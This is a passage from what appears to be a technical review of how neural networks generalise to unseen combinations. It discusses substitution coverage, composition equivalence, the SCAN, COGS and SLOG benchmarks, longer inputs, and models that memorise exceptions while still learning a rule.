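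| Patterns | Cells that differ from 111 | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

Changing any one cell reverses the answer, so all three nearest neighbours point to 0. Including the more distant patterns doesn't help. If a pattern at distance d has a vote of weight w(d), the votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 come to

−3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3).

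This can't be positive if closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones. The same holds whichever entry is hidden. Gray proved similar results for several standard methods, including a common class of kernel models.

Small two-layer transformers sometimes recovered the hidden entry. Gray also tested a richer rule that uses five cells and has 32 entries, eight of them hidden.

| Rule | Training | Successful runs |
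|---|---|---|
| XOR, each of the 8 entries hidden in turn | Four-step prediction, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, only the 6 entries that had failed in every run | Four-step prediction, 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| Five-cell rule | Four-step prediction, 50 passes | 10 of 10 |
| Five-cell rule | Four-step prediction, with each prediction rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Five-cell rule | One-step prediction | 0 of 10 |

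For XOR, a run counts as successful if it reaches at least 70% accuracy on the hidden entry, and the best runs reached 100%. The proof about similarity doesn't cover the five-cell rule, so the ten successful runs on that rule are weaker evidence against similarity than the XOR results. They show that more visible entries help, since the model sees 24 instead of seven. All ten runs still succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries hidden, but none succeeded with 16 hidden.

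Multi-step prediction mattered because the hidden entry left indirect traces in the data. The model used its predictions for one step as the input for the next, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors in nearby cells at the next step, which did count towards the loss. Gray checked that this was enough information with a program that solved the resulting equations. The program could never determine the hidden values from one step, but it always could from two, which gave about 31 equations for 12 or 13 unknown cells.

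Gray's experiment shows that a transformer trained by gradient descent can answer correctly where similarity to the visible entries would give the wrong answer. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether large language models do it when they learn from ordinary text. It also doesn't show that a transformer can learn a rule without evidence, because the data determined the missing answer.

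The experiment does not fully distinguish learning a rule from storing a table. A model could store eight separate entries and use the later errors to fill in the last one. Gray fitted a formula to two successful models and found that it matched XOR, but the formula had eight adjustable numbers, enough to match any table of eight entries. The experiment does rule out filling in the missing entry by similarity to the other seven.

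The indirect traces also distinguish this task from SCAN's jump split, where a network that would get "jump twice" wrong makes no training errors as a result, so training doesn't correct it. Detkov and Thomson's transformers likewise learned the held-out moves only when they had to predict the combined result of two actions.

Gray's second task is closer to an ordinary test of held-out combinations. A transformer had to identify two operations from numerical examples, write out a calculation using both, and name them. Seven operations gave 49 ordered pairs, and Gray held out one pair at a time. The transformer's accuracy on the held-out pairs averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9% to 73%, while the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. On seven of the pairs, Gray also tried a program that worked out a table for each operation from the training examples and then searched through all the combinations.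 It scored at least 99% on each pair, so the transformer learned much less about the operations than the data allowed.

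## Generalising by reusing interchangeable parts and familiar functions

A model can answer held-out combinations correctly without learning a general rule or comparing whole examples. If two parts of an input always have the same effect in the training data, the model can substitute one for the other. If a new series of operations has the same overall effect as one seen in training, the model can reuse what it learned from the earlier series. Both strategies handle inputs that a lookup table can't, and can produce test scores like those of a model that has learned the rule.

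### Swapping fragments with the same effect

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give a precise definition of swapping. Two input fragments are functionally equivalent if they give the same result whenever the rest of the input is the same. A learner has only the training set to judge this from, so the definition counts shared contexts. Let C(u, v) be the set of contexts in which both u and v occur in training. The two fragments count as equivalent at level k if

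|C(u, v)| ≥ k, and f(u, c) = f(v, c) for every c in C(u, v).

Suppose each input has three symbols and the output has one. What can a learner infer about "c d y", which is missing from the training set?

| Training examples | Inference about "c d y" |
|---|---|
| a b x → p, c d x → p, a b y → q | q, based on one shared context (k = 1) |
| The same three, plus a b z → r and c d z → r | q, based on two shared contexts (k = 2) |
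| The same three, plus a b z → r and c d z → s | None, because the fragments disagree before z |

Swapping can't handle some inputs. If e, g and w occur in only one training example, "e g w", then "e g" shares no context with any other fragment. Swapping then can't give an answer for "e g y", even if the underlying rule treats "e g" exactly like "a b".

Chang and colleagues represent all the possible swaps as a substitution graph. Every possible input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of a training set is every input connected to a training example by a path of one or more lines, or included in the training set itself. For example, if "c d" is also equivalent to "h i", then "h i y" is two swaps away from "a b y". Coverage depends only on the training set and on k, so a program can compute it before training.

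### How much evidence a swap needs

To test whether models generalise this way, Chang and colleagues built a two-hop task, in which the answer takes two steps:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

There were 50 symbols. The function f₁ was a table that assigned a random result to each of the 2,500 pairs of symbols, and f₂ was another random table that combined this result with the third symbol. Random tables rule out helpful regularities, such as a function that ignores the order of its inputs. The researchers used 70% of the entries in each table, which left about 61,000 possible inputs, and drew the training examples from these. The main model used the GPT-2 architecture, with 96 million randomly initialised weights. Its training data included the three symbols and the final output, but not the result of f₁.

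With 5,000 training examples, every test input made from familiar table entries was already within coverage at k = 1, but that was not enough for the model in practice. With 10,000 examples, accuracy was much higher on test inputs that were still within coverage at higher values of k. The model learned these inputs early, while accuracy on inputs with weak evidence improved late, even over 50,000 passes through the data.

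A rough calculation suggests why one shared context is poor evidence that two fragments are equivalent. Fragments with different intermediate results give the same output in a given context by chance one time in 50. Only about one pair in 50 is equivalent, so a match in one context is genuine only about half the time, compared with about 98% for a match in two contexts. Chance matches may not be the whole explanation, because the model's internal representations of equivalent fragments were also more alike for k above 3 than for k = 3.

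On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long training lasted. No learner could have done better, because each of these inputs needed at least one random table entry that was missing from training. The differences within coverage are more informative, because the training data contained the answers to those inputs.

In this task, swapping is also close to learning the rule, because a model that treats all equivalent fragments alike has in effect reconstructed the first table. But it needs a lot of data to learn from shared contexts which fragments are equivalent.

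### How the data requirement grows

Chang and colleagues proved how much data a learner needs if it relies on swaps with at least k shared contexts. For n symbols, it needs roughly nᶜ random training examples to cover all the familiar combinations, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. For comparison, there are on the order of n² entries in the two tables and n³ possible inputs. A learner that swaps fragments therefore needs more examples than are needed to show each table entry once, but far fewer than a lookup table of complete inputs would need.

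For 50 to 200 symbols, the researchers then found the smallest training set with which a model reached 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 passes of reaching 99% on the training set.

| Model | Measured exponent |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 68 million weights | 2.13 |
| GPT-2 design, 96 million weights | 2.26 |
| GPT-2 design, 1.5 billion weights | 2.28 |
| Mamba, a sequence model without attention | 2.00 |

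With an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the required data by about 4.8. Making the model about twenty times larger didn't reduce this growth. The small differences between the GPT-2 models probably mean little, since the researchers located each threshold only to within about 25%.

Longer chains needed more data, with an exponent between 2.5 and 2.61 for three tables in a row. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models to answer questions that took two to four steps, without writing out the steps. They found that the required data grew exponentially with the number of steps, while the required number of layers grew linearly. Introducing the questions in a planned order reduced the data requirement but didn't remove it.

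### When one symbol affects the output twice

Swapping works badly if a symbol influences the output along two paths. Chang and colleagues created this situation by letting the second table use x₂ directly as well:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃).

Suppose "a b" and "c d" have the same intermediate result. They can still give different outputs when followed by x, because the second step also depends on the second symbol, which is b in one and d in the other. A learner can safely swap such fragments only if they also share their second symbol, as "a b" and "c b" do.

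This removes most of the evidence. In the original task, each familiar fragment shares its intermediate result with about 35 others. On average, fewer than one of these also shares its second symbol.

The 96-million-weight model learned the original task abruptly once it had about 20,000 training examples. On the two-path task, it still fell short with 50,000 of the 61,000 possible examples. The 1.5-billion-weight model did no better, and Mamba had the same difficulty. The GPT-2 model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data. Even then, it gave two fragments with the same intermediate result similar representations only if they also had the same second symbol, x₂. It had learned something closer to a separate solution for each value of x₂ than to a single first step.

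So far, all these models were direct models, which train to give only the final output. Step-by-step models train to write the intermediate results as well. Chang and colleagues found that writing the intermediate results reduced the exponent for three tables from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had fairly similar exponents, because each step became a separate lookup. (An exponent below 2 can't continue indefinitely if training has to show every table entry, so it describes only the range tested.)

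Written steps helped less with the two-path task. They improved accuracy, but it stayed imperfect in conditions where the step-by-step model mastered the original task. Writing down the result of f₁ makes explicit what "a b" and "c d" have in common, but the model still has few examples showing which part of the second step depends on that result and which part depends on x₂.

### Combining facts the model already knows

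In other two-hop experiments, the training set includes every individual step. A model might learn "Ana's boss is Ben" and "Ben was born in Lima", and then have to give the birthplace of Ana's boss without writing "Ben" first. The missing answer follows from facts in the training set, unlike the random entries missing from Chang and colleagues' training sets.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, taught a small transformer a large set of artificial facts, along with questions that combined some of them. Other facts appeared only on their own. The results depended on the second fact:

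| First fact | Second fact | New combined questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used in combined questions | Used in combined questions | Perfect accuracy, after a delay |
| Seen only on its own | Used in combined questions | Improvement later in training |
| Used in combined questions | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports that using a fact as the first step doesn't help either. The model needs training examples that use the fact as the second step.

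"Ana's boss" and "Ben" give the same answers in many practised questions, such as those about an employer or a home town, so the model could in principle swap one for the other in a question about a birthplace. The models evidently didn't learn to do this by themselves, and Chang and colleagues' definition doesn't cover the swap, because it applies only to inputs of fixed length and "Ana's boss" takes up two positions while "Ben" takes up one.

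Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tested almost exactly this. They repeated each individual fact with a placeholder symbol that made it as long as a two-step question and put its relation in the position of the second step. The training set still contained no combined questions that used the held-back facts, which were 5% of the total. Accuracy on those questions rose from near zero to complete success. They then removed parts of the method:

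- With only the held-back facts in the new format, the model failed on questions that combined them.
- With only some of the held-back facts in the new format, it succeeded on only some of the questions.
- With no combined questions at all in training, it failed on every kind of combined question.

Coverage explains all three results. "Placeholder, Ben" and "Ana, boss" now occupy the same positions, and the practised facts give them shared contexts. Without the practised facts in the new format, or without the combined questions, the fragments share no contexts that would show they are interchangeable.

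Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, had less success with sentences in natural language. Their models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but none of nine ways of adding training data helped the models combine facts about people who had never appeared in a combined context. They suggest that such exposure is necessary. Venuto and Venuto's result is an exception for individual facts, but it doesn't show whether models can combine facts about people missing from combined contexts altogether.

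Small transformers can also reuse a step they have learned. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained them to add numbers with wrap-around, with some numbers written out and others represented by variables. The models handled new combinations of variables and numbers, and used the same internal component for addition whether the numbers were written out or represented by variables.

### Operations that add up to a familiar function

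Reusing a whole function is a different shortcut. Two chains of operations have composition equivalence if they compute the same overall function. Pruthi, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using operations on strings of letters. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" keeps the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first in a tie. Each input string had six different letters, so applying "mode" to it directly always gave the alphabetically first one.

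| Chain | Result for "dcfoji" | Result for "ektogm" |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then filter | io | eo |
| Filter, then sort | io | eo |
| Sort, then mode | c | e |
| Mode, then sort | c | e |
| Filter, then mode | i | e |
| Mode, then filter | Nothing | e |

Swapping the order of sorting and filtering never changes the result, and neither does swapping sorting and taking the mode, so these equivalences are exact. Swapping filtering and taking the mode changes the result for "dcfoji" but not for "ektogm", so their equivalence is only approximate.

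A model trained on "filter, then sort" can therefore answer "sort, then filter" by mapping both to the same function, without having learned what either operation does. The pairs "a b" and "b a" in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' number task are equivalent in the same way.

Pruthi and colleagues compared two sets of operations. One contained "sort", "filter", "mode", a fixed letter substitution and two ways of joining strings. The other contained six random one-to-one mappings from letters to letters. No two chains of these mappings were equivalent unless the researchers added an operation that did nothing.

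The researchers trained small transformers on 80% of the possible chains and tested them on the rest. With the random mappings, the direct models learned the training chains but scored exactly 0% on new ones, for every chain length from two to six. A 12-layer model performed similarly to the main three-layer one. Step-by-step models scored almost perfectly. When they added the do-nothing operation, the direct models also scored almost perfectly, because a new chain could now be a training chain with that operation moved.

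This failure is evidence against the idea that networks learn the parts whenever storing combinations takes more memory. A chain of letter mappings is itself a letter mapping with 26 entries. At length six, the training set had 576 chains, so storing each one separately would take about 15,000 entries. Storing the six original mappings would take only 156, yet the direct models didn't learn to store and combine them.

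Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, found a similar contrast with chains of five mappings. Step-by-step models generalised after training on about 100 of the 3,125 possible chains, while direct models didn't generalise even after training on 2,000.

They suggest that the number of passes through the network explains the difference. A direct model has to carry out the whole chain in one pass. To apply F and then G, it needs F in an earlier layer than G, and to apply G first, it needs the reverse. It may therefore have to learn copies of the same function in several layers. A step-by-step model makes a new pass for each result it writes, so it can use the same layers every time.

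### How much familiar functions explain

To measure the effect directly, Pruthi and colleagues grouped chains of six string operations into classes whose members compute the same or similar functions. They then varied how many of these classes occurred in both training and test, though no test chain appeared in training. The accuracies below are for direct models, with 1,000 sample strings used to detect the equivalences.

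| Classes shared between training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Most of the successes were on chains from shared classes. Accuracy didn't reach 100% partly because some equivalences held for only some inputs, and partly because some classes had very few members. In a related experiment with the do-nothing operation, each class had seven chains, and a model needed four or five of them in training before it could handle the others. So a direct model needs examples of several ways of writing a function before it can recognise it, much as Chang and colleagues' models needed several shared contexts. Gemma 3, a pretrained language model with one billion weights, also did better after fine-tuning when more classes were shared.

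Two results suggest that direct models can sometimes generalise without these shared classes, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the classes are necessary. Ramesh and colleagues trained direct models on chains of one letter mapping and one reordering of positions. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the models could handle all 625, although each pair had a different overall effect. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that models with small starting weights also learned to subtract 2 and then 8, although no training pair subtracted 10 in total.

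These tasks are easier in one respect, because their steps don't have to be done in sequence. A mapping changes which symbols appear and a reordering changes where they appear, so a model can work on both at once. Additions and subtractions also give the same total in any order. With random letter mappings, a model has to finish one step before starting the next, which seems much harder for direct models to learn.

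### Equivalences that a test misses

Whether a test contains familiar functions depends on how carefully the designer checks for them. Pruthi and colleagues ran pairs of chains on many input strings and put two chains in the same class if their outputs matched at a rate above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, chains that agree on 90% of inputs count as different functions, so one can go into training and the other into the test.

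| Threshold | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 28% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 84% | 91% |

Direct models scored 84% on supposedly new functions under the strictest standard for calling two chains equivalent, but 4% under the loosest, which separated even weakly related chains. Both tests used the same operations and the same kind of model. A researcher who checked only for nearly identical functions could easily conclude that direct models had learned to combine operations.

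### Familiar operations in unfamiliar positions

Step-by-step models don't depend on composition equivalence in this way, but they do depend on where operations occur in training. Pruthi and colleagues call this module coverage. They measure it by how often each operation appears in each position, and how often it appears next to each other operation. For chains of length L, the difference between training and test positions is

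D = (1/L) Σⱼ Σₘ p_test(m, j) log [p_test(m, j) / p_train(m, j)],

where p(m, j) is the share of chains with operation m in position j. D is zero if the two sets have the same distribution.

As D increased, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models that gave each position a fixed label were more sensitive to D than those that used the distance between symbols, especially with random mappings. The method for increasing D could also reduce the number of different chains, in one case from 360 to 50, but accuracy still fell after the researchers controlled for this. Changing which operations were neighbours did less harm with random mappings, unless the test included pairs that had never been neighbours in training.

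Ramesh and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave each function its own position in training. The models didn't generalise to chains with functions in other positions unless the training set included some examples of such chains. Adding 100 of them was partly successful. Models trained only on single functions, with all other positions empty, didn't learn to chain them at all.

Composition equivalence can also affect step-by-step models. With the string operations, these models sometimes wrote incorrect intermediate results but still gave the correct final answer. With random mappings, the final answer was correct only when all the working was too. A correct answer from a step-by-step model therefore doesn't show that it carried out the steps it wrote.

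### Programs that do the same job

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Meta's pretrained language model Llama 3 8B. They used material from *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a set of coding tests that its makers keep updating so that models are less likely to have seen the problems. The model had to predict a program's output from its code and input. Many of the programs were different solutions to the same problem, so they computed the same overall function with different code.

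The researchers chose nine problems with six programs each. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples, which included programs for none, five or all nine of these problems. For each problem included, four of the six programs went into the fine-tuning set.

Accuracy rose substantially when the model had trained on other programs for the same problems, but fine-tuning without them improved it only slightly. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't simply linking a name to an answer. The effect varied between problems. The model did reasonably well on "distanceTraveled" only after training on other solutions, while on "minLength" it improved without them.

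The evidence is weaker here than in the string experiments. The programs differed in length, libraries and structure, and the researchers couldn't control how often particular operations occurred. They don't claim composition equivalence is the only cause. Training on a problem might also teach the model what answers to that problem usually look like, such as small whole numbers, which would help even if the model learned little about the function itself. They also assume the model had not practised predicting program outputs before fine-tuning, and their only check was its score at that point.

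### What should count as unseen

Most tests of compositional generalisation treat every held-out combination as unseen. Pruthi and colleagues argue that the combination's overall function should also be new. A designer can check this by running the chains of operations on sample inputs and separating any that often give the same output. To avoid confusing two kinds of difficulty, the designer should also keep each operation's positions similar in training and test, unless the test is about positions.

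This standard can matter a lot for SCAN. A SCAN command has no separate input string, so its action sequence serves as the overall function. Every command with "after" has an equivalent with "and". For example, "walk left after run" and "run and walk left" both give RUN LTURN WALK. When a random 80% of commands form the training set, about four fifths of the two-clause test commands therefore have an equivalent there.

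The jump split meets the standard because no training command has the same output as any test command. The around-right split meets it only partly. Its training set excludes "walk around right" but includes "walk right twice and walk right twice", which has the same output.

The jump results also show that networks can do more than swap equivalent fragments. "Walk" and "jump" fit into the same commands but never give the same output, so they are not functionally equivalent. Yet Patel and colleagues' transformers handled "jump" almost perfectly after training with enough other verbs. To do that, a network has to learn that changing the verb changes the output in a corresponding way.

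## Behaviour on new structures, longer sequences and exceptions

A network that treats "jump" as a verb may still fail on a sentence that is longer or more deeply nested than any in its training set. The table compares how three solutions would handle four kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Input | Stored table | Substitution within coverage | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known word in a new slot ("jump twice") | A stored answer, such as WALK WALK | Correct if the word has the same effect as one already used there | JUMP JUMP |
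| Longer sequence | A stored answer of familiar length | No answer | Correct |
| Deeper nesting | A stored answer with familiar nesting | No answer | Correct |
| Exception to the rule (past tense of "go") | "Went", if it occurred in training | "Went", if it occurred in training | "Goed" |

A lookup table can only return outputs it has stored, so its mistakes are always well formed. For example, WALK WALK is a valid action sequence even when it is the wrong response to "jump twice". Most of the wrong answers that Jiang and colleagues collected on the jump split were of this kind, so checking only whether the outputs looked sensible would have missed them.

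Chang and colleagues define substitution only for inputs of the same length, so it does not cover longer inputs. Exceptions also weaken it, because if two fragments lead to different outputs in even one context, they cannot be swapped in any context.

### New words and new phrases in COGS

A network can separate content from structure and still store each structure as a fixed template. Suppose it has the template "A ate the B on the C", where any suitable noun, such as "hedgehog", can fill each blank. It has no template for "The pizza in the oven burned", where the longer phrase comes before the verb. To process that sentence correctly, it would have to learn that "the pizza in the oven" can go wherever "the pizza" can.

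The COGS scores of Jiang and colleagues show this pattern. The last column gives the scores of their best model, which they trained with invented words and a method based on mutual exclusivity.

| Gap in the training data | Standard transformer | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| New words in familiar structures | 82.8% | 90.3% |
| Verbs with a different arrangement of arguments | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Verbs in a different class | 97.4% | 99.9% |
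| Modified phrases in a new role | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deeper nesting | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| All 21 gaps | 76.1% | 81.1% |

Because 18 of the 21 gaps are lexical, a model could score 85.7% overall without answering any structural question correctly. A model that scores 81% overall may therefore not generalise structurally at all.

Results on SCAN are similar. Invented verbs greatly improved the transformer's score on the jump split, but they didn't help an LSTM on the maximum compound divergence splits, where familiar functions take unfamiliar phrases as arguments. The pretrained model T5-11B scored almost perfectly on the jump split but only 2–17% on three of the maximum compound divergence splits.

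The COGS nesting scores probably make the networks look worse than they are. COGS names each variable in the output after a word's position in the sentence, so in "A hedgehog ate the cake", the hedgehog is x₁ and the cake is x₄. A sentence nested twelve deep is longer than any in training and needs variable names that the network has never produced. Moisio and colleagues consider both the extra length and the new names practically impossible for standard networks to handle. We therefore can't tell from the near-zero scores whether a network has learned how nesting works.

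Modified subjects pose a milder version of this problem. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" come late in the sentence, so the network never sees a low-numbered variable in such a phrase. *ReCOGS* suggests that the network might be learning this as a restriction. Adding phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects raised accuracy on the modified subjects from 0 to about 25%.

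Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 32% accuracy, with large differences between runs. They then kept the new phrases in subjects but removed them from objects, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. If variable numbering had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have stayed about the same, because the network still saw modified phrases with low-numbered variables. With a different output notation, accuracy was 17% before the removal and 6% after it, so numbering may matter a little.

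A better explanation is that the new phrases help most when they share positions with the old ones. If "a man painting the spaceship" can be an object, as "the cake on the plate" can, that is evidence that they are the same kind of phrase, so the network can learn that both can be subjects. Jiang and colleagues proposed the same condition for single words.

The notation can turn a structural test into a lexical one. In another version, the logical form treated "painting" the same way as "on" or "beside". Accuracy rose to 84%, and was still 82% when the phrases occurred only in subjects. The network had already seen the same structure in subjects with a different linking word, so it no longer had to use a structure in a new role.

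Jabbar and others argued in 2025 that the original subject test is not well posed. As part of their argument, they showed that pretrained language models, whose training data included such subjects, pass it easily. Moisio and colleagues reply that this result shows only that the test is hard for models without such training. They think it is reasonable to expect a network to handle a subject more elaborate than any in its training data, because people can understand subjects more elaborate than any they have encountered.

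### Longer commands

Zhou and colleagues tested how transformers handle longer commands, using their extended version of SCAN, which allows any number of clauses joined by "and" and "after". They trained the transformers on commands up to a certain length and tested them on commands up to twice as long. Accuracy was about 15% when the training commands had at most 62 words. It rose to over 80% when they had up to 250, even though the test commands were then much longer too.

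This is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers can't handle sequences longer than those they were trained on. But it's unclear exactly what helped, because longer training commands also contain more clauses and more ways of joining them. Training on longer commands can also hurt performance on other tests, since shorter ones gave better results on new uses of "jump".

Longer inputs can also cause failures unrelated to memorising. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs a position encoding, extra information about where each word is. If each position has its own learned label, training on 62-word commands never adjusts the label for position 63. A network could therefore have learned the right rule and still fail because the labels for later positions are untrained.

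Encoding the distance between two words avoids part of this problem, because most distances in a long command also occur in shorter ones. This may be why Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models performed better on operations in unfamiliar positions when they used distances.

Unfamiliar positions can't fully explain the results of Zhou and colleagues. Every version of their test included lengths up to twice the training length, yet the model failed most of one version and passed most of another. A direct test of the effect of position would keep the training commands the same and change only the position encoding.

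### Nesting and position in SLOG

COGS tests only three kinds of sentence structure that are absent from training. SLOG, a 2023 extension, tests 17, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Six involve nesting depth, four put a modifying phrase in a new position, six involve questions with words such as "who" or "what", and one involves what a relative clause leaves out.

The table compares two standard networks with three hybrid systems. The standard networks are a transformer trained from random weights, shown in the first column, and LLaMA, a pretrained language model. The hybrids all use BERT, a pretrained network that represents each word in its context. In AM-Parser, a network gives each word a grammatical type, and hand-written rules combine the words. The system in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) also uses fixed rules to combine words. The system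 in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) uses a small network that learns how to combine them.

| Test | Transformer | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Wei, fixed rules | Wei, learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, 3 deep | 98.7% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases, 5–12 deep | 13.1% | 20.6% | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| "That" clauses, 5–12 deep | 0.9% | 12.1% | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
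| Clauses inside clauses, 5–12 deep | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases in subjects | 0.0% | 28.9% | 57.6% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| All 17 gaps | 27.1% | 40.1% | 70.8% | 75.9% | 67.3% |

The standard transformer did almost perfectly on phrases nested three levels deep but poorly on those nested five or more levels deep. A learner with a general rule for nesting should handle both. However, the deeper sentences are also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

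The hybrids show that nesting and position are different problems. Wei's system with learned rules was perfect at every nesting depth but failed completely when a prepositional phrase modified the subject. The hybrid with fixed rules did well on those subjects but usually failed on deeply nested "that" clauses.

In the system with fixed rules, a word's type specifies whether the word combines with something to its left or its right. Wei argues that this is why the system beat AM-Parser in all five categories that involve a modifier's position or a gap in a relative clause, by an average of 30 percentage points. The system did worse than AM-Parser in all six nesting categories, by an average of 32 points. Wei acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training and in how they produce the output, so direction may not be the only cause.

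Replacing BERT with DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger pretrained network, raised the overall score to 90.7%. This is an impressive result for a hybrid, but the fixed rules combine the phrases, so it isn't evidence that a network learned to combine them.

The system with learned rules comes closer to providing such evidence. Its network repeatedly updates each word's state using only the states of the word's immediate neighbours. However, Wei gave it extra supervision by training it to reproduce grammatical types derived from a hand-designed grammar, whereas a standard transformer is trained only on sentences and their logical forms.

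The system's average score of 41.4% on questions that contain modified nouns is misleading. Wei sorted these questions into ten grammatical patterns, and the system got every question right in six of them (414 questions) and every question wrong in the other four (586). It could handle "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" but not "What did a mouse award to a girl?", in which the missing item is the verb's object.

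Pretraining on other structural tasks can help without any built-in rules. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that two versions of such pretraining raised T5's accuracy by 8 and 14 points on clauses nested five or more levels deep, in a test that used a notation without variables.

### Facts and exceptions

Some words, phrases and facts have to be stored whole. The rule that produces "jumped" from "jump" doesn't produce "went" from "go". The meaning of the idiom "kick the bucket" can't be worked out from "kick" and "bucket", and the capital of France can't be worked out from the word "France". Cheng and Lippl give the example of the German word "Gift", which means poison. A learner that guessed its meaning from the English word, because similar words in related languages often share a meaning, would get it wrong.

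Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied when one model can learn both a rule and a set of arbitrary facts. Each of their training inputs x is a long list of random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is

y = sign(w · x),

where w is a hidden list of weights that stays the same for every input. With probability ε, the label is a coin flip. The model isn't told which labels are which. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also remember the coin flips.

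A linear model faces a trade-off, because weights that match the rule say nothing about the coin flips. Kernel models, which predict from similarity to the training examples, can do better. A simple example measures similarity as

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ².

Here ρ is the overlap between two inputs. It is about 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two different random inputs. The second term squares ρ, which makes it negligible for different random inputs, so the model can use this term to store each label separately with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. The model learns the rule through the first term, which combines small contributions from many examples.

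If the penalty on large weights is close to zero, any such model with μ⋆ above zero remembers all the facts. For models trained on squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the ratio at which remembering everything costs nothing:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

At this ratio, the model that remembers every fact also learns the rule as well as any model of this type can. The ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so a training set with more facts needs a larger memorising term. If μ₁ is relatively larger, the model must forget some facts to learn the rule as well as possible. If μ₁ is relatively smaller, the model remembers every fact but learns the rule less well.

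Even the best of these models learn the rule slowly. When the training set is large, quadrupling it halves their error on new inputs, while an ideal learner's error would fall to a quarter. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can both match the ideal rate and remember the facts.

Another experiment tested the idea on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels for 1,228 cars. With a representation learned by a four-layer network, the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs also reproduced the label of every car. With a random representation, the best final layer got many of the car labels wrong. But cars look quite different from cats and dogs, so this is easier than memorising a cat labelled as a dog in the training set.

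### An exception that breaks a ranking

Cheng and Lippl studied exceptions that directly contradict a rule. In their main example, a model learns a ranking of nine items from neighbouring pairs (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on). It also learns one exception, that 6 beats 4, so items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. The model should memorise the loop and still infer that 1 beats 3 and that 3 beats 7.

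Such loops occur in Texas Hold'em poker, where one starting hand can be favoured over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Cheng and Lippl checked that inferences like "3 beats 7" are usually right in this game.

They proved that a kernel model gives each item j a rank rⱼ and compares two items it has never seen together by calculating rⱼ − rₖ. For a training pair with the correct answer y (1 or −1), its output is

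m × y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ), where m = a / (a + λ).

Here a is the share of the model's representation that belongs to the pair as a whole, and λ is the rescaled penalty on large weights. The proof assumes that all items are equally similar to one another and that the representation stays fixed during training. When λ is zero and a is above zero, m is 1 and the model memorises every training pair, including the exception.

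When a is between 0 and 1, the exception typically makes the ranks rise from item 4 to item 6 instead of falling. This lowers the ranks of the items before the loop and raises those of the items after it. If a or λ is large enough, the model wrongly predicts that 7 beats 3. Without the exception, kernel models with a below 1 never make this kind of mistake.

A strong penalty on large weights can also make the model forget that 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6, although it still answers correctly that 6 beats 4. Researchers often use such penalties to improve performance on new examples, so it is surprising that the penalty can damage both memory and inference here.

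Cheng and Lippl found similar problems when they fine-tuned versions of the language models Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 on sports results and poker hands. The models generally did better than chance on new pairs from the same side of the loop. Across the loop, some did well and others scored below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers trained only the final layer, stronger penalties eventually made the models consistently wrong about items 3 and 7, as the theory predicts.

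### When memorising helps with new combinations

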